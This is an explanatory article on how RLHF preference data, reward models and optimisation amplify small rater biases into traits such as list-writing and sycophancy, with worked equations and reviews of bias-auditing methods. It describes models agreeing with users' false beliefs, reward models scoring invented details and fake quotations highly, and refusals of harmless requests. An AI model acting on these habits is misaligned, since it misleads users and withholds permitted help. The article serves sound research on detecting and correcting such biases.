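# Tracing reinforcement-learned traits back through the reward model to preference data

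## How comparisons become a reward and a reward becomes behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices and scores each answer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. Developers use RLHF for qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as tone or tact. It can also produce unintended habits, such as flattery, long answers, bullet lists where a sentence would do, and refusals of harmless requests. Because these habits come from the scores, searching the training documents for their source may turn up nothing.

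The policy is the language model being trained. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. Here, a trait is a measurable tendency of the policy across many prompts, such as how often its answers contain a list.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two answers to the everyday question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, avoiding caffeine and keeping the bedroom dark. The other gives much the same advice and some more, under headings, with a numbered list for tonight, bullet points for every day and a rule of thumb at the end. If a trained policy answers nearly every such question in the second form, the lists must have a source.

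### The starting model

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large amount of text, mostly from the web. At that stage it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given the question about sleep, it might well add three more questions about sleep.

Supervised fine-tuning changes this by continuing the same next-token training on prompts paired with good responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this stage, with demonstrations that contractors wrote by hand. Their model, InstructGPT, set the three-stage pattern (demonstrations, comparisons, reinforcement learning) that Lambert still treats as the canonical recipe, though current recipes have many more stages.

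A trait learned in supervised fine-tuning can be traced directly to the demonstrations. If the contractors wrote lists, the model will write lists, and anyone with access to the demonstrations can count the lists.

### From comparisons to a score

For the next stage, raters judge responses that a model has written. Each record of preference data consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the one the rater chose. To collect many records at once, Ouyang and colleagues had a team of about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

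The label doesn't record why the rater chose an answer. A rater who picked the longer answer about sleep may have liked the list, the extra tip about morning light, or just the impression of effort. Raters also disagree. In the InstructGPT project, two raters made the same choice about 73% of the time.

To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every response a number r, and makes the probability that a rater chooses A over B depend only on the difference between their two numbers:

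$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If responses A and B have equal scores, raters should choose A 50% of the time. If A scores 0.5 more than B, they should choose it 62% of the time; a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 2 means 88%. (The difference is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose A.) Since only differences enter the formula, adding ten points to every response to the same prompt would not change any prediction. A score of 1.3 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt. For this reason, the basic measurement in tracing a trait is the reward gap, which is the mean reward of responses that show the trait minus the mean reward of responses to the same prompt that do not.

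The reward model is the network that learns these numbers. Developers typically take the fine-tuned language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single score for a prompt and response. They then train it to make the recorded choices probable, by minimising, over all the pairs,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

When the two scores are equal, this loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response is ahead by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it is behind by 2, so the loss is largest when the reward model confidently prefers the rejected response. If many pairs differ only in that one answer has a list, and raters choose the list 62% of the time, the loss on those pairs is smallest when the list adds about 0.5 points to the score. A slight overall preference among raters is therefore enough to give lists a consistent bonus, even if no rater believes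 that answers should have them.

Real pairs are never that clean, and the reward model has to learn from thousands of muddled choices which features correlate with being chosen. It does this about as well as one could expect, given how often raters disagree. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of their raters, the models predicted those raters' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining raters' choices with 69.6%. But these accuracies don't show whether the model scores the quality that raters cared about or a feature that usually came with it.

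### From scores to behaviour

In the third stage, Ouyang and colleagues used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy receives a prompt, such as the one about sleep, and samples a response. The reward model scores the response, and an update to the policy's weights makes high-scoring responses more likely. The cycle then repeats with fresh responses from the updated policy.

Left to run freely, this process tends to go wrong, because the score is only a stand-in for what people want and a policy can drift into text that the reward model scores too highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text: it is zero when they agree everywhere and grows as the policy comes to favour text that the starting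 model would seldom have written. KL-regularised training means maximising reward minus this penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write it as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where x is the prompt, y a response, π the policy and π_base the starting model. The number β is the optimisation strength: the larger it is, the cheaper it becomes to move. (Many papers, including the InstructGPT one, put β in front of the penalty, so that their β is the inverse of this one.) The problem has an exact solution,

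$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

The formula multiplies the probability of each response the starting model might give by a factor that grows with the response's score. If the answer with the list scores 0.5 more than the plain one, its odds against the plain one rise by a factor of 1.65 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 4. Practical algorithms only approximate this formula, but it is a good guide to what they do. It also shows that the starting model matters, because this kind of training reweights what the model would already sometimes have written. The model must therefore have produced lists at some rate before the scores could favour them.

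Best-of-N sampling applies a reward model without any training. Researchers draw N responses from the starting model, score them all and keep the highest. If one answer in five contains a list and lists always win, a draw of four will return a list 59% of the time. N has roughly the same role as β in training, and since the policy's weights stay fixed, researchers can use best-of-N as a low-compute preview of how a reward would change behaviour.

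InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which needs an extra network to estimate the expected reward, so that the update can reflect whether a response did better than expected. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the simpler group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops that network and compares responses to the same prompt with one another. If the policy writes four answers to the sleep question that score 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.0, GRPO subtracts the group's mean (1.4) from each score and divides by the standard deviation (0.37). This gives advantages of about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

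Every token in a response shares the same advantage. If the fourth answer won because of its advice on caffeine but was also a list, the update makes bullet points more likely along with the advice. Over thousands of prompts, such accidents should mostly cancel out, but a feature that repeatedly accompanies high scores will keep being reinforced. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantage estimate also depends on the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards. The answers must differ in a feature for the comparison to favour it, so when every answer in a group is a list, the comparison cannot favour lists any further.

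Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between scores, so scores of 1.00, 1.02, 1.04 and 1.10 produce exactly the same four advantages as the scores above. On prompts where the sampled answers are otherwise equally good, a weak preference for lists in the reward can therefore affect training about as much as a strong one. Lambert describes the same bias on questions that nearly all sampled answers get right or nearly all get wrong. Lambert also describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits the division.

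Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, trains the policy on the chosen and rejected responses themselves, without a separate reward model.

### Why the trait needs an intermediary

In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy trains on text it has just written, and the training set holds only the prompts. So the usual method of explaining what a language model has learned, looking for the documents it learned from, turns up little. The answers about sleep that shaped the final policy were written during training, and they are lost unless the developers logged them.

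At this stage, raters' preferences affect the policy only through the reward model's scores. The reward model also scores many responses that no rater saw, by extending whatever pattern it found in the comparisons. For example, the raters might have seen lists only in answers to practical questions, where lists are often useful. The reward model might then give the same bonus to a list in reply to someone who is grieving, even though no document contains such an answer and no rater approved one.

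The comparisons contain model-written responses, some of them lists, and when training is iterated, some of these come from earlier versions of the policy. But these responses influence the policy only through the reward model, which uses them to learn what deserves a high score.

### The two steps of an attribution

An explanation of a trait therefore has two links, and each needs its own evidence.

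The first step is to test whether the reward favours responses with the trait over responses to the same prompt without it. If the trait is a tendency to write lists, one would collect answers with and without lists across many prompts, score them all and compute the average difference in reward. A clear positive gap makes the reward a plausible cause. A gap near zero suggests that the cause is elsewhere, and the demonstrations are the first place to look. Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning will show whether that stage made lists more frequent. The average gap can mislead under strong optimisation, because a few responses with extreme scores may influence the model more than typical responses do.

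The second link, from the reward to the comparisons, concerns what in the raters' choices made the reward model favour the trait. One can check whether raters chose the answer with a list more often when the two answers were otherwise alike, or try to find the individual comparisons responsible. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach, estimating how much each comparison raised or lowered a reward model's error on a validation set built to expose a given bias.

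Shapira and colleagues divide their theory of sycophancy (agreement with a user's false beliefs) into the same two parts, how comparisons produce a reward and how a policy changes under that reward. Their reason, which also applies to other traits, is that optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create it. Once the first step of the search has found a reward gap, the search therefore has to move back to the source of the reward. The reward gap looks the same whether raters preferred lists, for example, or the reward model wrongly learned to favour lists from choices they made on other grounds.

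### Rewards with several terms

Many current rewards combine learned scores, rubric items and fixed rules, rather than using the single learned score described so far. A rubric is a list of written criteria, such as "mentions caffeine" or "suggests a doctor if the problem persists", and a language model acting as judge usually scores each criterion separately. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists style, consistency and length among the qualities developers may want to reward besides correctness. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores, a global score and code-based checks, and cites recent technical reports as a sign that such signals also matter in large-scale training. The developers of the leading models publish too little for outsiders to know exactly what goes into their rewards.

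*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains a model to write research reports, weights its reward 0.5 for the rubric score, 0.2 for the required format, 0.2 for citation quality and 0.1 for sufficient use of search. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) combines a rubric judge with a fixed length penalty, which is zero up to 4,096 tokens and rises linearly to 0.5 at 8,192 tokens. A single training run can also use different kinds of reward for different kinds of prompt. According to Lambert, the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training mixed automatically checkable rewards on reasoning problems with preference reward models for general use.

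With a reward like this, the first step in attribution is to identify which term favours the trait. If the policy answers the sleep question in lists, the cause might be a learned preference score, a format rule, a rubric item that rewards "clear structure", or several of these at once. The second step depends on the cause. For a learned score, it is to search the comparisons the score was trained on, and for a rubric item, it is to examine the item's wording and the judge model's habits. A length rule has no comparisons to search, only a number that a developer chose.

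## How a small bias in the comparisons is amplified into a trait

For a reward that is a single learned score, Shapira and colleagues turn both links of an attribution into equations. Their subject is sycophancy, but most of the mathematics applies to any trait. (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a different bias, a shift in raters' judgement when they work under sustained strain.)

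In one of their test prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and wrongly guesses that it can. Suppose the starting model agrees with the guess 30% of the time and corrects it the other 70%, and that raters shown one answer of each kind choose the one that agrees 62% of the time. A reward model that has learned their choices exactly will score agreement about 0.5 higher than correction. The equations show how much a bias of this size can change behaviour.

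### From the reward to the policy

In the exact solution given earlier, training weights each of the starting model's responses by exp(βr). Let g be 1 for a response that agrees and 0 for one that corrects, so that the average of g is the rate of agreement. After ideal training, that average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[g\,e^{\beta r}\big]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]$$

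Both averages on the right are over responses from the starting model. Subtracting the starting rate of agreement gives the identity at the centre of the theory:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive if agreeing responses tend to have larger weights exp(βr), and negative if corrections do. Every term on the right refers to the starting model, so a developer could in principle estimate the change before training by sampling its responses and scoring them. The identity also holds if g measures something else, such as the number of bullet points.

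When a response either has the trait or lacks it, the identity becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where p is the starting rate, m₁ is the average weight of the responses with the trait, and m₀ is the average weight of the others. In the example, let corrections score 0 and agreeing answers 0.5. At β = 2 the weights are 1 and 2.72, and Z is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2.72, or 1.52. The change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 / 1.52, which is 0.24, so agreement rises from 30% to about 54%.

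If the starting model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward would have raised agreement to 2.7%. The difference comes from the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 here and 0.21 in the earlier case. A model that is already sure about muscle and fat, whatever the user thinks, produces few agreeing answers for the reward to reweight.

For small β, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately

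$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g, r) = \beta\,p\,(1-p) \times \text{reward gap}$$

The theoretical reason for measuring the reward gap is that, under weak optimisation, its sign determines whether a trait becomes more or less common. The table compares the weak-optimisation estimate with the exact result for a gap of 0.5.

| β | From 30%, exact | From 30%, estimate | From 1%, exact | From 1%, estimate |
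|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.4% | 40.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 53.8% | 51.0% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 72.0% | 6.9% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 98.5% | over 100% | 60.0% | 6.0% |

The estimate is good at β = 1 but useless at β = 10. The last row also shows that a low starting rate delays a trait without preventing it.

If the starting model agrees half the time, training at β = 1 makes it agree 62% of the time, which matches how often the raters chose agreement. At β = 10 it agrees 99% of the time, so training has amplified a modest majority among raters into nearly uniform behaviour in the policy.

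For best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues derive a similar identity, in which the change equals

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

Here U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the given one. A response wins a draw of N if none of the other N − 1 scores higher, which happens with probability U^(N−1). The proof assumes no ties, so the formula does not apply to an example with only two possible scores. We can still count directly, as we did for lists. All four responses are corrections 24% of the time (0.7⁴), so best-of-four agrees with the user 76% of the time.

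Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the agreement rate would still be 76% if the gap were 0.01. Real scores also vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, which weakens the effect. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are 0.5 apart, best-of-four picks an agreeing answer only about 41% of the time. KL-regularised training at β = 2 would still give 54%. Best-of-N therefore predicts the direction of a change from training better than its size.

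### From the comparisons to the reward

The gap itself has to come from the comparisons. When raters compare two agreeing answers, their choice shows which of the two they prefer, but it cannot lift agreeing answers as a group above corrections. Only a mixed pair, with one answer of each kind, can do that. (This is strictly true only in the theory, which fits a separate score to every response. A real reward model uses the same weights for all responses, so what it learns from other pairs can spill over.)

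Shapira and colleagues therefore summarise the raters' bias by the mixed-pair bias statistic. For every mixed pair, take the probability P that raters choose the agreeing answer, convert it to log-odds, and average over the pairs that the starting model would produce:

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{\text{mixed pairs}}\left[\log \frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

If raters choose agreement half the time in every pair, B is 0. If they choose it 62% of the time, B is 0.49.

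Theorem 4 assumes that the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and that the reward model can give any score to any response and has learned from unlimited comparisons. Under these conditions, the reward gap is positive exactly when B is positive. The proof gives the stronger result that the reward gap equals B, the average log-odds in mixed pairs.

Raters need not be so orderly, and Theorem 5 drops the assumption that they follow the Bradley-Terry model. Let ε be the average error in the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs, and suppose that all the probabilities involved, real and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

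$$\text{reward gap} \;\geq\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 3 percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.33, so a bias of 0.5 guarantees a gap of at least 0.17. If the average error is 5 points, the term is 0.56, which is larger than the bias, so the theorem no longer guarantees a positive gap.

Some allowance of this kind is necessary. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing answers and two corrections in which the raters' preferences run in a circle. An agreeing answer usually beats one correction, which usually beats the other correction, which usually beats the agreeing answer. No set of scores can reproduce such a circle. Here B is 0.32, but the best-fitting rewards have a gap of −0.07, slightly in favour of correction.

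B measures a bias toward whatever the user believes. B can be positive for users on both sides of the same dispute, so balancing the opinions in a dataset would not remove the bias.

The 62% in the example is an invented figure. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured something close to it in three public collections of human comparisons. They used a language model to flag responses that agree with a user when they shouldn't. In 80% to 87% of pairs, the model flagged both responses or neither. Their figures for the remaining pairs imply that the agreeing response won about 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public website), 58% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF (choices by crowdworkers) and 50% in Community Alignment (choices by annotators in five countries). With those win rates, agreement in the example would rise from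 30% to roughly 40%, 45% and 31%, respectively, at β = 2.

These conversions are rough because they treat every mixed pair in a collection as if it had the same odds, and because the flags are uncertain. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three language models grade the same Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF responses, any two models gave the same flag only 71% to 78% of the time.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024) that raters are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's views. Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive or spares the user embarrassment. Shapira and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the rater may share the user's mistake. A rater who also believes that muscle turns into fat will choose the answer that agrees with the user because it looks correct.

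This should happen most often when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that such comparisons produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than comparisons judged by someone else, but they don't test this. Comparing the three public collections can't settle it either, because they also differ in subject matter and in what raters were asked to do.

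### When averages mislead

The reward gap and B are both averages, and under strong optimisation a few extreme scores can outweigh them. In a variant of one of Shapira and colleagues' counterexamples, every agreeing answer scores 1, 99 corrections in 100 score 0, and the hundredth, perhaps an unusually good explanation, scores 4. The mean gap is 0.96 in favour of agreement, and at β = 1 agreement rises from 30% to 43%. At β = 2 it falls to 9%, because the rare corrections, each weighted by e⁸ (almost 3,000), now outweigh all other answers combined.

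Conversely, if a reward model greatly overrates a few rare agreeing responses, strong optimisation can make the policy sycophantic even though the average gap favours correction. Comparing the exponential averages m₁ and m₀ at the intended β guards against this only if the samples include the rare responses. A sample of 64 corrections has a 53% chance of missing a response that occurs one time in a hundred.

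The share of raters who prefer agreement doesn't determine the sign of the gap either. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers score 1 point more than a correction, while the tenth is so fawning that it scores 10 points less and almost never wins. Raters then choose the agreeing answer over the correction 66% of the time, but the mean gap is −0.1. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist no matter how large the majority for agreement is.

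This second case seems to matter little in practice, because training makes the fawning answers very rare and the remaining agreeing answers score well. With the numbers above, agreement falls only if β is below about 0.02, and at β = 1 it rises from 30% to 51%. Here the majority vote would have been a better predictor than the mean gap.

### Tests on public reward models

To see how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from SycophancyEval, a test set from Sharma and colleagues. In each prompt, the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. Shapira's team sampled 128 responses per prompt, half with the model instructed to support the user's view and half with it instructed to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the responses.

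The mean score favoured the correction on most prompts, but it favoured agreement on roughly 30–40%. The share favouring agreement was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to ordinary responses from a different model. A larger N produced more sycophancy on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less on the others. This is good evidence for the step from reward to behaviour, because the gap was calculated from one set of responses and correctly predicted the direction of change in another.

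They also compared this second model with a version trained with PPO, and the PPO version was more sycophantic over the whole set of prompts. The theory allows this even if the reward favours correction on most prompts, because each prompt's contribution also depends on how often the starting model agrees. Suppose 35% of prompts have a gap of 0.5 and a starting agreement rate of 30%, while the other 65% have a gap of −0.5 and a starting rate of 5%. At β = 2, overall agreement rises from about 14% to 20%. It is uncertain whether this explains the PPO result, since the researchers used an existing checkpoint and did not train it against the three reward models they had measured.

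Using instructed responses weakens the measurement. A model told to support the user may well write in a warmer or more assertive tone, and the reward models may have scored that tone. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts are also poor tests of sycophancy. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

The best-of-N test only partly addresses the worry about tone. If a reward model favours warmth, and agreeing answers are usually warm, selecting for reward will increase agreement even if the model doesn't favour agreement itself. The distinction hardly matters for forecasting behaviour, but it matters a great deal for tracing the trait to its source, because the relevant comparisons would then be those in which raters chose the warmer answer, whether or not it agreed with the user.

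None of these experiments tests the step from comparisons to reward. A direct test would vary how often agreement wins in mixed pairs, train a reward model on each version of the data, and check whether the gap changes too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited real comparisons but did not train a model on them. Shapira and colleagues support this step with theorems that assume unlimited data and an unrestricted reward model.

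The equations for the policy are idealised too. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that multiplying all the scores by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by it, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. Their GRPO experiment used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.02, which corresponds to β = 50. If the formula held exactly, a reward gap of 0.5 would multiply the odds of agreement by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. A 600-step training run like theirs will presumably stop far short of that policy. How far it gets depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the algorithm, none of which appears in the formula.

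### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to the comparisons, but they think removing human bias there is often infeasible, so they propose changing the reward instead. They aim to stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs while changing its other effects as little as possible. They consider all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, and choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would have produced.

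They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that ordinary training would produce it if one subtracted a penalty λ from the score of every response that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the muscle example, λ is 0.5, which cancels the gap. The method removes only the agreement that training would have added, so agreement stays at 30% instead of rising to 54%. In the earlier example with a rare high-scoring correction, the right penalty is 0.57 at β = 1 and zero at β = 2, but the mean gap is 0.96 in both cases, so subtracting it would overcorrect.

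Computing a separate λ for every prompt would take too much compute in large-scale training, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a version with a single λ for all prompts. It prevents agreement from increasing on average, though not on every prompt.

The correction changes the balance between answers that agree and answers that correct, but leaves the relative probabilities within each group the same as in ordinary training. The policy therefore still learns most of what it would have learned from the reward, including the effects of the reward's other faults. If vague corrections score better than clear ones, the policy will still favour vague ones, and it will now give them more often.

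Lamparth and colleagues found this kind of side effect when they added a length penalty to the reward of a small Llama model. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, which did not happen without the penalty. They have not shown that a penalty on agreement would do the same, but their result is a reason to measure other traits after adding such a penalty.

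The correction also needs a reliable detector of agreement. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral reply can be hard to distinguish from mild endorsement. Training against an imperfect detector will reward responses that agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so the developer must also know which beliefs are false. Otherwise the policy will learn to contradict users who are right.

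Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their correction. They cite Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), which reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting an agreement signal read from a model's activations. A related method had mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) identified a direction in reward models' activations that separates agreement with a user's suggested answer from disagreement, and removed it. It then measured how often an initially correct reward model switched to the user's wrong suggestion. This rate fell from 36.5% to 16.0% for one reward model on one set of questions, but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% for another on a set of mathematics questions.

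## Finding out what a reward model rewards

Shapira and colleagues chose their trait, agreement, in advance, and their best-of-N test could not separate a reward for agreement from a reward for the warm tone that often accompanies it. Anyone tracing a trait is likely to face both problems, because many attributes might matter and they tend to occur together. Some methods show only that an attribute correlates with a high score, while others change the attribute and show that the score changes. Neither result proves that a policy trained on the score will acquire the trait.

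### Regressing the score on measured attributes

The cheapest method uses samples from the policy itself. One draws several responses to each of many prompts, scores them with the reward model, measures attributes such as length or the number of list items, and fits a linear regression:

$$r(x,y) \approx a_x + \sum_i g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here φᵢ is a measured attribute, and its coefficient gᵢ estimates how much one more unit of φᵢ adds to the score when the other measured attributes stay the same. Each prompt has its own constant aₓ, because only differences between responses to the same prompt affect training.

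Measuring a reward model's biases on data pooled across prompts can be badly misleading. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models, using AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. In the pooled data, the correction cut the average magnitude of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within single prompts, however, it left the four strongest reward models with negative correlations, three of them larger in magnitude than before the correction.

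Attributes that occur together are harder to deal with. Imagine a reward model that gives an answer 1 point for containing specific details and nothing for length, and suppose that 100 answers to the sleep question fall into these groups:

| | No detail | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 10 |
| Long | 10 | 40 |

The long answers average 0.8 points and the short ones 0.2, so a regression on length alone gives length a coefficient of 0.6, even though the reward model ignores it. Adding detail to the regression gives the correct coefficients, 0 for length and 1 for detail, but only if detail is measured perfectly. If the classifier that detects detail mislabels one answer in five at random, both coefficients come out at 0.44, and collecting more samples would not correct them. Since length is easy to count and detail is hard to judge, regressions like this will tend to exaggerate the role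 of length.

*One Bias After Another* audited five open reward models. For each of ten language models, it correlated the reward for a response with how much more probable that response was under that model than under the others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. The reward models may well reward or penalise certain language models' styles. But a response that resembles one model's writing may also be more accurate or better organised, which could produce the same correlation.

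As with warmth and agreement, an association may be enough to forecast a trait but not to trace it to its source. If the reward model favours detail but the regression points to length, researchers will look in the wrong comparisons.

### Changing one attribute at a time

To find out whether an attribute itself affects the score, one can score pairs of responses that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that attribute (counterfactual pairs), and average the score differences across pairs.

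Some pairs are easy to make. To test for a bias against hedging, *One Bias After Another* added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an answer and changed nothing else of substance. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When only the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy in choosing between the correct and wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%.

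Changing most attributes means rewriting the whole response. Researchers usually use a language model for this, which tends to change other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed how far these extra changes can distort the result. They took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. A review's first letter should not affect its reward, so the correct effect of starting with a vowel was about zero.

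One of these reviews had typos in 30% of its words and scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the consonant version to start with a vowel again. This third version had no typos either, and it also scored −5.6.

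Let y be a response with the attribute, y₀ a rewrite without it, and y₀₁ a rewrite of y₀ that restores it. The two estimates are

$$\Delta_{\text{single}} = r(y) - r(y_0), \qquad \Delta_{\text{double}} = r(y_{01}) - r(y_0)$$

For the film review they are −2.0 and 0. The double rewrite works because both versions it compares have passed through the rewriter, so any change the rewriter always makes cancels out. For responses that lack the attribute, the same steps run in the opposite order. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

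The proof that the method gives the right average rests on two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This fails if, for example, the rewriter adds headings whenever it adds detail and removes them whenever it removes detail. The double rewrite would then count the effect of headings as part of the effect of detail. The second is that the side effects and the attribute contribute to the score separately. If detail raises the score more in polished prose than in sloppy prose, the method will measure its effect in polished prose, because the rewriter has polished both versions.

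The direction of the change can also matter, because removing lists from answers that have them may change the score more than adding lists to answers that don't. Reber and colleagues therefore estimate the two effects separately as well as together.

On real reward models, their method found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than a simple comparison of responses with and without each attribute. They suggest that much of the reported "length bias" in reward models may come from how researchers measured it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60, so there is little reason to rewrite them only once.

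*One Bias After Another* found that the direction of the length effect depends on the reward model. It compared incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems with correct solutions that were either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477 words). An older reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one more often when the correct one was verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the bias toward long answers, did so less often when it was verbose, and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. However, the verbose versions came from a single rewrite, so part of the penalty for verbose solutions may be due to other changes in that rewrite.

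### Letting a language model propose the attributes

Counterfactual pairs can only test an attribute that someone has thought of. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model suggest attributes that seemed more common in high-scoring responses. Another model then rewrote sampled responses with and without each attribute. They kept the attributes that the reward model favoured and a judge model disfavoured, generated variations on them, and tested again. For the final tests, they used rewriter models from three companies, so that one rewriter's habits were less likely to explain the result.

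They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which then led a widely used ranking of reward models. Across 20 topics, the search produced 17 candidate biases, of which 10 passed a strict significance test for both the reward model and the judge. One candidate was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics, which the search found by accident. A typo in one sampled response led to the hypothesis that the reward model favored typos. Typos actually lowered the score by 0.40 points, and repeated words lowered it more, but extra spacing raised it by 0.91 points in the next round.

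Another candidate was an unsourced quotation attributed to an official, in answers about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader pattern and tested responses with invented details of any kind. The reward model scored these 2.52 points higher than their counterparts, which means odds of about 12 to 1 in their favor under the Bradley-Terry model, though the judge preferred them only 16% of the time. An automatic search can therefore find a real effect but describe it too narrowly, or name an attribute that merely accompanies the one responsible, so someone has to read the pairs of responses.

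*RewardExplainer* (2026) used a similar procedure, starting from 50 response pairs scored by another open reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. It produced six candidate mechanisms, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning three reward models on data built from such mechanisms improved their results on two tests of bias. This is some evidence that the mechanisms were real, though it doesn't show how much each one matters.

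### Searching for the highest and lowest scores

Another way to avoid choosing attributes in advance is to look for the responses that score highest and lowest. If responses are limited to a single token, one can test them all. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. One small Gemma-based model ranked variants of "love" and "wonder" near the top, and slurs and words for murder and rape near the bottom.

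The rankings also contained results that few people would have thought to test for. The ranking for the "worst" thing ever was not simply the reverse of the ranking for the "greatest", and non-committal answers such as "depends" scored well on both questions. A related search over short phrases found "Jews" among the lowest-scoring answers to both questions. Christian and colleagues suspect that, as a side effect of training for harmlessness, a reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention a group of people.

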